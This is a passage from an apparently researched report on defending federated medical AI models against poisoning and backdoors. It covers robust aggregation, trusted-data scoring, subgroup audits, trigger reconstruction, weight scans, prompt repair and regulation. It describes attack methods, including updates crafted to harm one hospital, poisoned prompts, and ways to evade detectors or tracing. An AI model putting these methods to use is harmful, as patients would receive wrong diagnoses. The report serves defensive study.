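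The averages over all attackers also give little support for unweighted robust rules at four hospitals. With one heart hospital attacking, accuracy was 64.3% under unweighted FedAvg and 64.1% to 65.0% under the unweighted robust rules. The weighted median, geometric median and centred clipping reached about 69% to 70%. The robust rules helped more with six sites. Under attack, unweighted FedAvg lost 8.8 points on the breast cancer data, while the robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9. On the skin data, it lost 9.4 points and they lost 2.2 to 5.5.

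### Which hospitals pay for the protection

A robust rule has drawbacks even if every hospital is honest, mainly for hospitals with atypical updates. Malkani measured each hospital's influence on the shared model relative to the equal share it should have had. Switzerland, the smallest and most atypical of the heart hospitals, had between 49% and 66% of its equal share under the unweighted rules and no influence under the weighted median.

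Robust rules do not always penalise small hospitals. On the skin data, the largest centre sent the most unusual updates, and the unweighted median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share. The smallest centre gained influence, and its accuracy rose from 76.6% under unweighted FedAvg to 91.3% under the geometric median. Overall accuracy still fell, from 49.6% to 44.2%, because the rule discarded much of what the model could have learned from the largest collection.

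Krum did worst because it discards every update but one. On the breast cancer data, it chose the update from Canada, which had only 40 patients, more than four times as often as an equal split would give, and the C-index fell from 82.0 to 69.0 without any attack. Multi-Krum came much closer to FedAvg on average but excluded one of the skin centres entirely.

Unweighted centred clipping, by comparison, stayed within 0.2 points of unweighted FedAvg on the skin and breast cancer data and beat it by 2.5 points on the heart data. But most projects weight hospitals by how many records they hold. On the skin data, switching from weighted FedAvg to unweighted centred clipping would lower a project's score by over five points, from 54.8% to 49.4%.

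An attacker can also exploit the median to harm one hospital. In one attack, the attacker set every parameter one standard deviation below the honest average, well within the range of honest updates. On the heart data this did less harm on average than any other attack, and under unweighted FedAvg the worst-served honest hospital lost only 0.3 points. Under the median it lost 9.5 points and under the geometric median 8.6, which the overall accuracy would not have shown. The median ignores how extreme a value is but still depends on which side of the middle it is on, and here the attacker was on the harmful side for every parameter at once.

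### Malkani's recommendations and their limits

Malkani draws four recommendations from the results:

1. Check the number of sites before choosing a rule. Six or fewer hospitals rule out Bulyan. Krum and Multi-Krum are unsuitable for four hospitals, and for six if two may be bad.
2. Keep record counts out of the step that filters updates. A project that wants weighting can apply it after the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum has chosen what to keep, or it can use unweighted centred clipping.
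3. Use leave-out controls when testing a defence.
4. Monitor results for each hospital separately.

The first, third and fourth take little effort and are well supported. The second is right for a consortium like the skin centres, where weighting gave one hospital control, but it fits the heart results less well. When Cleveland attacked, accuracy fell by a total of 20.2 points with unweighted centred clipping and 14.2 with the weighted version, which also started from a higher accuracy. The unweighted version was much fairer, though. Before any attack, its accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 70.7%, compared with 61.6% for the weighted version. So a small consortium without a dominant member may have to choose between higher average accuracy and better results for its worst-served hospital.

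Malkani's preference for centred clipping is also based mainly on the heart and skin data. On the breast cancer data, centred clipping let through more than twice as much attack damage as the median did.

The study covers only federations of four and six sites, and only linear models or a linear layer on a frozen network. A deep network trained from scratch gives an attacker far more parameters in which to hide a change. The breast cancer test sets contain 32 deaths in total, so their results for single regions are very uncertain. Malkani also assumes that hospitals report their record counts truthfully.

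The study's most important limit is that every attack was meant to lower general accuracy, and none planted a backdoor. A rule that did well in this study might still fail to stop a backdoor, and Fenaux and colleagues' attack gives some reason to expect that.

### Scoring sites against trusted data

All of these rules judge a site by the other sites, which is why they need an honest majority. A coordinator with some trusted records can judge each site separately. *FL-OA* (2026) credits FLTrust, by Cao and colleagues, as the first method to do this with a dataset held by the coordinator. In each round:

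1. The coordinator trains the current model on its trusted records and obtains its own update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It scores each site by how closely the site's update points in the same direction, and sets negative scores to zero:
$$T_i=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_0}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}\right).$$
3. It rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages them using the scores as weights:
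$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i.$$

If every score is zero, the version in *Federated Art Chase* applies $\Delta_0$ itself. That study kept back 100 trusted images per class.

Suppose the model has two parameters and the trusted update is (0.10, 0). A site that sends (0.08, 0.06) scores 0.8. An attacker who sends (4, 3) also scores 0.8, but rescaling shrinks the update to (0.08, 0.06). An update of (−4, 0) scores zero and has no effect. But an honest children's hospital might send (0, 0.10) because its patients' records contain patterns that the trusted records lack, and that update also scores zero. Whether the method uses an atypical hospital's update therefore depends on the choice of trusted records.

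*FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) deals with this by giving each group of similar sites its own trusted dataset. It applies FLTrust within each group and then combines the groups. On CIFAR-10, with 100 participants in ten groups, it improved on FLTrust's accuracy by more than 50% under two attacks. On wildlife photographs from three African regions, an attack cut FLTrust's accuracy from 63.8% to 43.0% and the grouped version's from 64.6% to 60.3%, but plain averaging did best with and without attacks. This is a warning that a defence can reduce accuracy more than the attack it is meant to prevent, although training was short in that test, so the result may be a poor guide to the final models.

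Grouping also works poorly for small consortia. If a group contains one hospital, the formula divides that hospital's score by itself, so any update with a positive score gets full weight. And each group needs enough trusted data. When Rassou and Gonzalez divided 100 trusted handwritten digits among ten groups instead of giving each group 100, accuracy without an attack fell from 96.3% to 78.8%.

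Other methods test what an update does to the model. *FedGraM* (2025) describes RONI, which builds the shared model with and without each site's update and removes the updates that most increase the error on trusted validation data. *OptiGradTrust* (Karami, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2025) combines a measure of this kind with five others, including the update's length and its similarity to the trusted update and to other sites' updates. On Alzheimer's MRI scans with uneven data, it was up to 1.6 points more accurate than FLGuard, an earlier defence. That is a small gain for a much more complicated system, and the attacks tested, like Malkani's, did not include hidden triggers.

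Hospitals may be reluctant to give the coordinator patient records for this purpose. FL-OA lets a third party hold the trusted dataset and help audit the updates. For a consortium that uses secure aggregation, *PRoVeFL* (2026) proposes a protocol that applies robust rules while keeping each update private. The protocol also lets sites check that the coordinator applied the rule correctly.

Judging by FeTS, many medical projects can collect a few hundred expert-checked cases. These should include every patient group the model will serve. The project should also keep a separate set for the final test, because a model guided by the expert-checked cases in every round will tend to score well on them.

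### A procedure for four, six and twenty sites

The consortium should first decide how many bad sites it wants to withstand, then work out the largest share of the records that this many sites could hold. If that share is more than half, the weighted median, geometric median and centred clipping are unsafe. The consortium should then test the remaining rules on its own data with no attack, with each hospital attacking in turn, and with each hospital left out in turn. It should compare the results hospital by hospital.

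A group of four hospitals can plan for only one bad site. If two might be bad, no rule that only compares updates can help. For one bad site, the options are the median, the geometric median and centred clipping. Centred clipping is a reasonable first candidate, and its weighted version is also worth testing if no hospital would hold a majority of the total weight even after another had left. Protection will be weak either way, so a trusted dataset would help more than a more sophisticated rule.

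With six sites, a consortium can use every rule in the table except Bulyan to defend against one bad site. Unweighted centred clipping is again a good starting point if dropping the weights barely reduces performance. If it reduces performance a lot, as it did for the skin centres, Multi-Krum with weights applied after selection is a good alternative. It scored 52.7% there without an attack and lost only 1.7 points when centre 0 attacked, but the consortium needs to check whether it keeps excluding the same honest hospital. Against two bad sites, only the median, geometric median and centred clipping remain usable, and the trimmed mean is again the same as the median.

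With twenty sites, Bulyan can handle up to four bad ones and Krum up to eight. Mixing neighbouring updates and then taking their trimmed mean is simpler and has better theoretical support when the sites differ. The trimmed mean should trim more sites than the consortium expects to be bad. In Nayak's simulation, which trimmed 30% from each end, accuracy stayed near its normal level until about 20% of sites were bad and broke down as their share approached 30%. If the consortium has no good estimate of how many sites are bad, it could test the rule proposed in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), which estimates in each round how likely each site is to be honest and weights the updates accordingly. Karakulev and colleagues report that it performed about as well as the best existing rules with 20 sites, up to nine of them bad, but they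 tested it only on everyday images and handwritten digits.

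## Testing the finished model and acting on a finding

A poisoned record or update that gets past the earlier checks may still be detectable in the finished model. A project can test that model regardless of how the hospitals trained it. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because the coordinator still receives the combined parameters.

### The tests in order

It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, because a model that fails one of them may not need the others.

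| Test | What the team needs | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the model file's hash with the training log | A signed log | Anything that entered the model before the log recorded the hash |
| 2. Measure accuracy and miss rate at the threshold doctors will use | A trusted test set that no training site has seen | Backdoors; harm to a small patient group |
| 3. Subgroup audit | Trusted labels and enough sick patients in each group | Backdoors; harm to a group that the test data don't identify |
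| 4. Weight scan | The parameters, and for some methods other models to compare | Backdoors that leave the parameters looking normal; poisoned prompts |
| 5. Trigger reconstruction | The parameters, some clean images and computing time | Triggers of a kind that the search doesn't cover |
| 6. Silent trial beside an independently built model | Live cases and a second model | Errors that both models share; triggers that nobody uses during the trial |

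In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on real patients but doesn't show doctors its answers. Detectors that need the training data belong to the earlier screening stage, and a hospital that buys a model usually can't run them.

### How many patients a subgroup audit needs

If a group has $n$ patients with the disease and a miss rate of $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

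At a miss rate of around 20%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 58 positive cases and about 25 with 10. The formula is crude for a group as small as ten, since it puts the lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable and gives a range of 6% to 51% for two misses in ten, so ten cases are too few to distinguish a good model from one that misses half the positive cases in the group.

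The team can also decide beforehand how many misses will trigger an alarm. The table below uses an assumed normal miss rate of 20% and a threshold that gives an unpoisoned model at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm.

| Sick patients in the group | 95% margin | Misses that raise the alarm | Chance of catching a rise to 30% | Chance of catching a rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points | 5 | 15% | 37% |
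| 25 | 16 points | 9 | 32% | 73% |
| 58 | 10 points | 18 | 48% | 94% |
| 100 | 8 points | 28 | 70% | 99% |
| 250 | 5 points | 62 | 97% | Nearly 100% |

With 58 sick patients, the audit would very probably catch an attack that doubled the group's miss rate. It would catch a rise to 30% only about half the time, and an attacker can aim for that smaller rise by changing fewer labels.

At the rate of pneumonia in the RSNA images, a team needs about 260 X-rays from a group to get 58 positive cases. For a disease that affects 2% of patients, it needs about 2,900. Searching the archive for known cases is quicker, but the team has to take them without choosing among them, because picking the clearest ones would make the miss rate look lower than it is.

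Auditing many groups also produces false alarms. With 17 separate groups and a 4% chance of a false alarm in each, an unpoisoned model has a 50% chance of failing the audit for at least one group. Retesting the model on new patients from the flagged group is better than raising the limit, which would let more real harm through. If the consortium can't find enough sick patients from a group, it should say so in the model's documentation and consider not using the model for that group.

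### Reconstructing a trigger

A backdoor makes the attacker's class unusually easy to reach, because a small patch is enough to move almost any image there. Trigger reconstruction, or trigger inversion, looks for classes that are too easy to reach. Many later methods build on Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

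$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The sum runs over a set of clean images. The first term is small if the pattern sends those images to class $t$, the second is small if the mask covers few pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The program then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. If $s_t$ is the size of the mask for class $t$ and $\tilde s$ is the median size, the class scores

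$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot\operatorname{median}_j|s_j-\tilde s|},$$

and a small mask with a score above 2 is suspicious. Suppose the masks for five skin diagnoses cover 90, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10, so the last diagnosis scores 80/14.8, or 5.4.

This rule can never flag a model with only two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no finding". The median mask size is halfway between the sizes of the two masks, so both score 1/1.4826, or 0.67, however much they differ. A project with such a model has to compare its masks with those of similar models trained on trusted data.

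Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, criticise Neural Cleanse for needing more than eight days to check a model with 250 classes. That is about 46 minutes per class, so the running time is tolerable for most diagnostic models. A bigger problem is that the search is designed for patch-like triggers, so it may find nothing unusual if the real trigger spreads thinly over the whole image. It also looks for a pattern that works on all the images, so it might miss a trigger that works only on children unless the team repeats the search with children's images alone. A small mask can also come from an accidental shortcut, such as one hospital's side marker, rather than a planted trigger.

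### Reading the weights

A weight scan examines the model's parameters without running it on any images. Yu and colleagues' program, DFBScanner, reads only the last layer, which turns an image's features $f(x)$ into a score for each class $i$:

$$z_i=w_i\cdot f(x)+b_i.$$

For the backdoor to work, the attacker's class $t$ has to outscore all the others on every triggered image $\hat x$. Each triggered training example therefore pushes the weights $w_t$ in the direction

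$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(1-p_t)\,f(\hat x),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $t$. It also pushes $b_t$ upwards. The traces differ from one network to another. In some of the backdoored models that Yu and colleagues examined, the target class had an unusually high average weight. In others, the average looked normal but $b_t$ was high, or only the upper part of the weights had shifted. DFBScanner combines several such measures into a score for each class and compares the scores with those expected from a clean model.

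Yu and colleagues tested the method on more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, covering 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them, wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, and took about a millisecond per model. The other methods they tested all detected less than 65%.

Even a false alarm rate below 1% matters if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, only about 9% of the models that DFBScanner flags would have one. An attacker who controls training and knows which measures the scanner uses could also try to keep those measures normal. A weight scan takes little enough compute to run on every model, but an alarm calls for further tests, and a clean result is only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

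### What TrojAI found

The US intelligence programme TrojAI is a useful check on such results because it tested many teams' detectors on models it had kept back. It began in 2020 and focused on finished models, since many organisations use models whose training data they can't inspect. In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the team has reference models for comparison. In large, complex networks, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger reconstruction needs far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach", especially as the models got larger.

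Detectors that worked on images also often failed on language, and adapting them took the teams significant work. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, for which traditional detection is computationally infeasible. The number of possible triggers helps explain why. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and a trigger can also be an abstract topic or the context of a conversation.

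Running both a weight scan and trigger reconstruction is reasonable for a small X-ray classifier, but neither gives much assurance for a hospital's language model. In either case, the team should test the detector on copies of the kind of model it uses, planting harmless triggers in some and leaving others clean. If the detector finds all of 20 planted backdoors, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of backdoors of that kind, though this estimate doesn't apply to other kinds.

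### Replacing a poisoned prompt

A weight scan can't find a poisoned prompt, because the foundation model's own weights are unchanged. Looking for clusters among the images' features may not work either. Khan and colleagues found that triggered images did not gather in one group, as they often do with ordinary backdoors. Their defence, DePLe, therefore replaces the prompt:

1. The hospital keeps the suspect prompt as a fixed reference.
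2. It starts a new prompt and trains it on a small set of trusted, labelled images.
3. Training rewards correct answers, and also rewards distance from the suspect prompt.

In symbols, the new prompt $p$ minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(p)-\frac1c\sum_{i=1}^{c}\lVert f_T(t_i')-f_T(t_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ is the number of diagnoses, and $f_T(t_i)$ and $f_T(t_i')$ are the model's numerical representations of diagnosis $i$ with the new prompt and the suspect one.

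| Model and X-ray dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 99.6% | 5.1% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA | 99.5% | 33.4% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 99.1% | 19.2% | 47.2% | 50.5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 100% | 54.4% | 84.1% | 83.4% |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA | 99.9% | 30.8% | 63.6% | 57.7% |
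| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC-CXR | 99.6% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 35.9% |

With DePLe, between 21% and 67% of attacks on tissue slides still succeeded. Averaged over all 12 combinations of model and dataset, DePLe reduced the attack success rate from 96% to 40%. Blurring or compressing the images first was less reliable. On X-rays, 46% to 91% of attacks still succeeded, though compression beat DePLe on two of the six tissue combinations.

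The new prompt was trained only on clean images, so it did not learn to associate the trigger with a diagnosis, and the attack's remaining 40% success rate does not necessarily mean the repair failed. Some of the remaining successes must be ordinary errors, which are common in models with a clean accuracy of 36% or 58%. Others are probably evasion, because the attacker tuned the noise to this foundation model. Khan and colleagues give no background rate for an unpoisoned prompt, so the share of each is hard to estimate.

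A hospital with enough trusted images for DePLe could instead delete the suspect prompt and train an ordinary new one. Khan and colleagues found that the reference prompt accounts for the gains in clean accuracy, but their tables don't compare how often attacks succeed under the two options. They leave attackers who know about the defence to future work.

### Comparing independently built models

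Tests before release can't find a trigger that nobody thinks to look for, but a second model might disagree with the poisoned one when somebody uses the trigger. Abtahi and colleagues propose monitoring for such disagreement with MEDLEY, a framework that runs several different models on each case and shows clinicians where their outputs differ. For a chest X-ray model, they would compare the current version with the previous two and with other vendors' models.

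Disagreements are too common to investigate each one as a possible attack. Abtahi and colleagues say expert radiologists disagree in about 3% to 5% of cases. MEDLEY would instead record each hospital's usual rate of disagreement and look for changes, such as a sudden rise in one patient group or for one diagnosis.

Monitoring has to count disagreements between models separately for each patient group, just as an audit does. Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, 2% of which are of children, and two models normally disagree on 5% of the X-rays. A fifth of the children have pneumonia, and after an update one model begins to miss half of the cases it used to find in children, while the other still finds them. Disagreements about children would rise from about 6 a month to at most 18, which a monthly count by age group should reveal. Across all patients, they would rise only from 300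 to about 312, well within normal variation.

Abtahi and colleagues label every MEDLEY configuration for poisoning "unvalidated". They don't know how much computing MEDLEY would take, how many alerts it would produce or how many of those would be false. The arithmetic above suggests it could detect an attack on a whole patient group. But an attack on one patient would produce a single disagreement, which a busy radiologist could easily dismiss.

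The larger difficulty is finding independent models. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different architectures, training methods and data are unlikely to share the same weakness. Different data matter most. When Kulkarni and colleagues changed the labels of the youngest patients, models with three different architectures all learned the error. Two vendors that train on the same public X-ray collections, or start from the same foundation model, could therefore produce models that give the same wrong answer. A shared prompt could have the same effect.

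Comparing versions over time has a similar weakness. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that if several current models agree with one another but not with older versions, medical practice has probably changed. That conclusion would be wrong if the current models had all trained on records poisoned with fake patients. Before relying on a second model, a hospital should ask its supplier which datasets and pretrained models went into it. A model trained only on the hospital's own checked records may be less accurate but more useful for comparison.

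### What to do after a finding

A failed audit or a reconstructed trigger is not proof of an attack, but the hospital should act before it knows the cause:

1. Stop using the model, at least for the affected patients, and return to an earlier version or to doctors working without it. An earlier version is safe only if it predates the poison.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone retrains. This includes the model from every saved round, the sites' updates if the coordinator can see them, the signed data manifests, access logs, and the exact inputs the model received in use.
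3. Repeat the failed test on new trusted cases.
4. Find patients whom the model may have harmed, for instance by running past cases through an unaffected model and having doctors review the differences.
5. Look for the source.
6. Retrain or repair the model, then repeat all the tests.

The stored inputs may contain the real trigger. If the image the model received differs from the original in the archive, the difference may be the trigger, and the access logs may show who could have added it.

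Retraining the model without each hospital in turn can help locate the source of the poisoning. If the model's miss rate for children returns to normal only when hospital C is absent, C is the likely origin. This works even if secure aggregation hid the individual updates, because it needs only the finished model from each run. With five hospitals, this takes five runs. If two hospitals may be responsible, the team has ten pairs to try, or 190 in a consortium of 20. The team also has to allow for the accuracy the model loses whenever a site is left out.

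A dishonest hospital can defeat this test by behaving honestly during the investigation. The problem would then disappear in every run, including those that included the attacker. Reusing the records that each site committed to in its original manifest makes this harder if the data were poisoned, but it doesn't help if the attacker altered the updates. With secure aggregation and no saved models or manifests, the consortium may never find out who was responsible. Abtahi and colleagues expect tracing to be extremely difficult in federated projects for this reason. If the members can't identify the attacker, they would have to retrain under closer supervision, for example with an enclave at every site, or give up the model.

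### Removing a backdoor or starting again

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned records is the most dependable repair, if the team has identified those records correctly. A federation can go back to a model it saved before the suspect site first contributed, if no other source had already poisoned that model.

Fine-tuning takes less work, but a backdoor often survives it. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models with patch backdoors for one pass on a tenth of the training data. Fine-tuning on clean images alone left attack success above 90%. When they also added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the images and kept the correct labels, which contradict the backdoor, attack success fell below 7%. The second method depends on reconstructing the trigger well.

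Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular records without retraining the whole model. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that none reliably removed the effects of poisoning, even with ample computing resources. The researchers specified which records to unlearn, but a hospital often wouldn't know which ones to choose.

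TrojAI added backdoor removal to its goals in 2022. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods can reduce the threat, but that no one has solved how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance. A defender therefore can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. Repair is a reasonable stopgap when doctors depend on a model and retraining will take months, but a consortium that can retrain should do so.

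Regulatory review can also delay a repair. In the United States, a manufacturer can agree a predetermined change control plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and then make the specified changes to its device without a new application. A consortium could ask to include retraining without a suspect site in its plan, so that an urgent repair wouldn't have to wait for a full review.

### What the law requires

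The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to guard against poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data ("data poisoning") and on pretrained components ("model poisoning"). The Act's use of "model poisoning" is confusing for federated projects, where the term normally refers to altered updates.

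Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires a notified body (an independent assessor) to review it. A tool that a hospital builds and uses only in-house generally needs no such review, so it would probably fall outside Article 15. That exemption does not cover devices passed to another legal entity, so it may not apply to a consortium's shared model.

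Article 15 doesn't apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. As of October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems already on the market by the new date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A poisoned model released in 2027 could therefore stay in use without ever meeting Article 15.

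The duty may also become narrower before it applies. The amended Act lets the European Commission limit requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, and the deadline for the details is 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that duplicate device law and having the Commission write rules tailored to medical AI, as caleaeuropeana.ro reports. This is a negotiating position, not yet law. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Device law has general software security requirements but doesn't mention poisoning, so the tailored rules would need to cover it to preserve what Article 15 adds.

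In the United States, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act already requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws, maintain secure development processes and list their devices' software components. The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity recommends threat modelling and security testing, and its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names data poisoning as a threat. Such guidance describes what reviewers expect to see but doesn't create legal duties.

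The Health Sector Coordinating Council, through which US healthcare organisations work with the government on security, previewed voluntary AI cybersecurity guidance in November 2025. The guidance includes model poisoning among the threats that incident plans should address.

| Text | Binding on medical device makers now? | Mentions poisoning? | Requires a specific poisoning test? |
|---|---|---|---|
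| EU AI Act, Article 15 | No, from 2 August 2028 | Yes | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | No |
| US section 524B | Yes, for connected devices | No | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | No | Not as a separate test | No |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No | Yes | No |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council preview | No | Yes | No |

Abtahi and colleagues correctly say that neither the FDA's framework nor the AI Act has specific requirements for adversarial testing. They want regulators to require such tests before approval, along with continued monitoring. Even without a specific testing requirement, Article 15 of the AI Act will oblige manufacturers to justify their measures against poisoning, and a notified body could reasonably ask for test results. Existing rules in the US and EU require manufacturers to report serious incidents, but a hospital that finds a backdoor before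 it has harmed anyone may have no duty to tell other users of the model. A consortium can create that duty in its agreement, with a deadline for warning every member.
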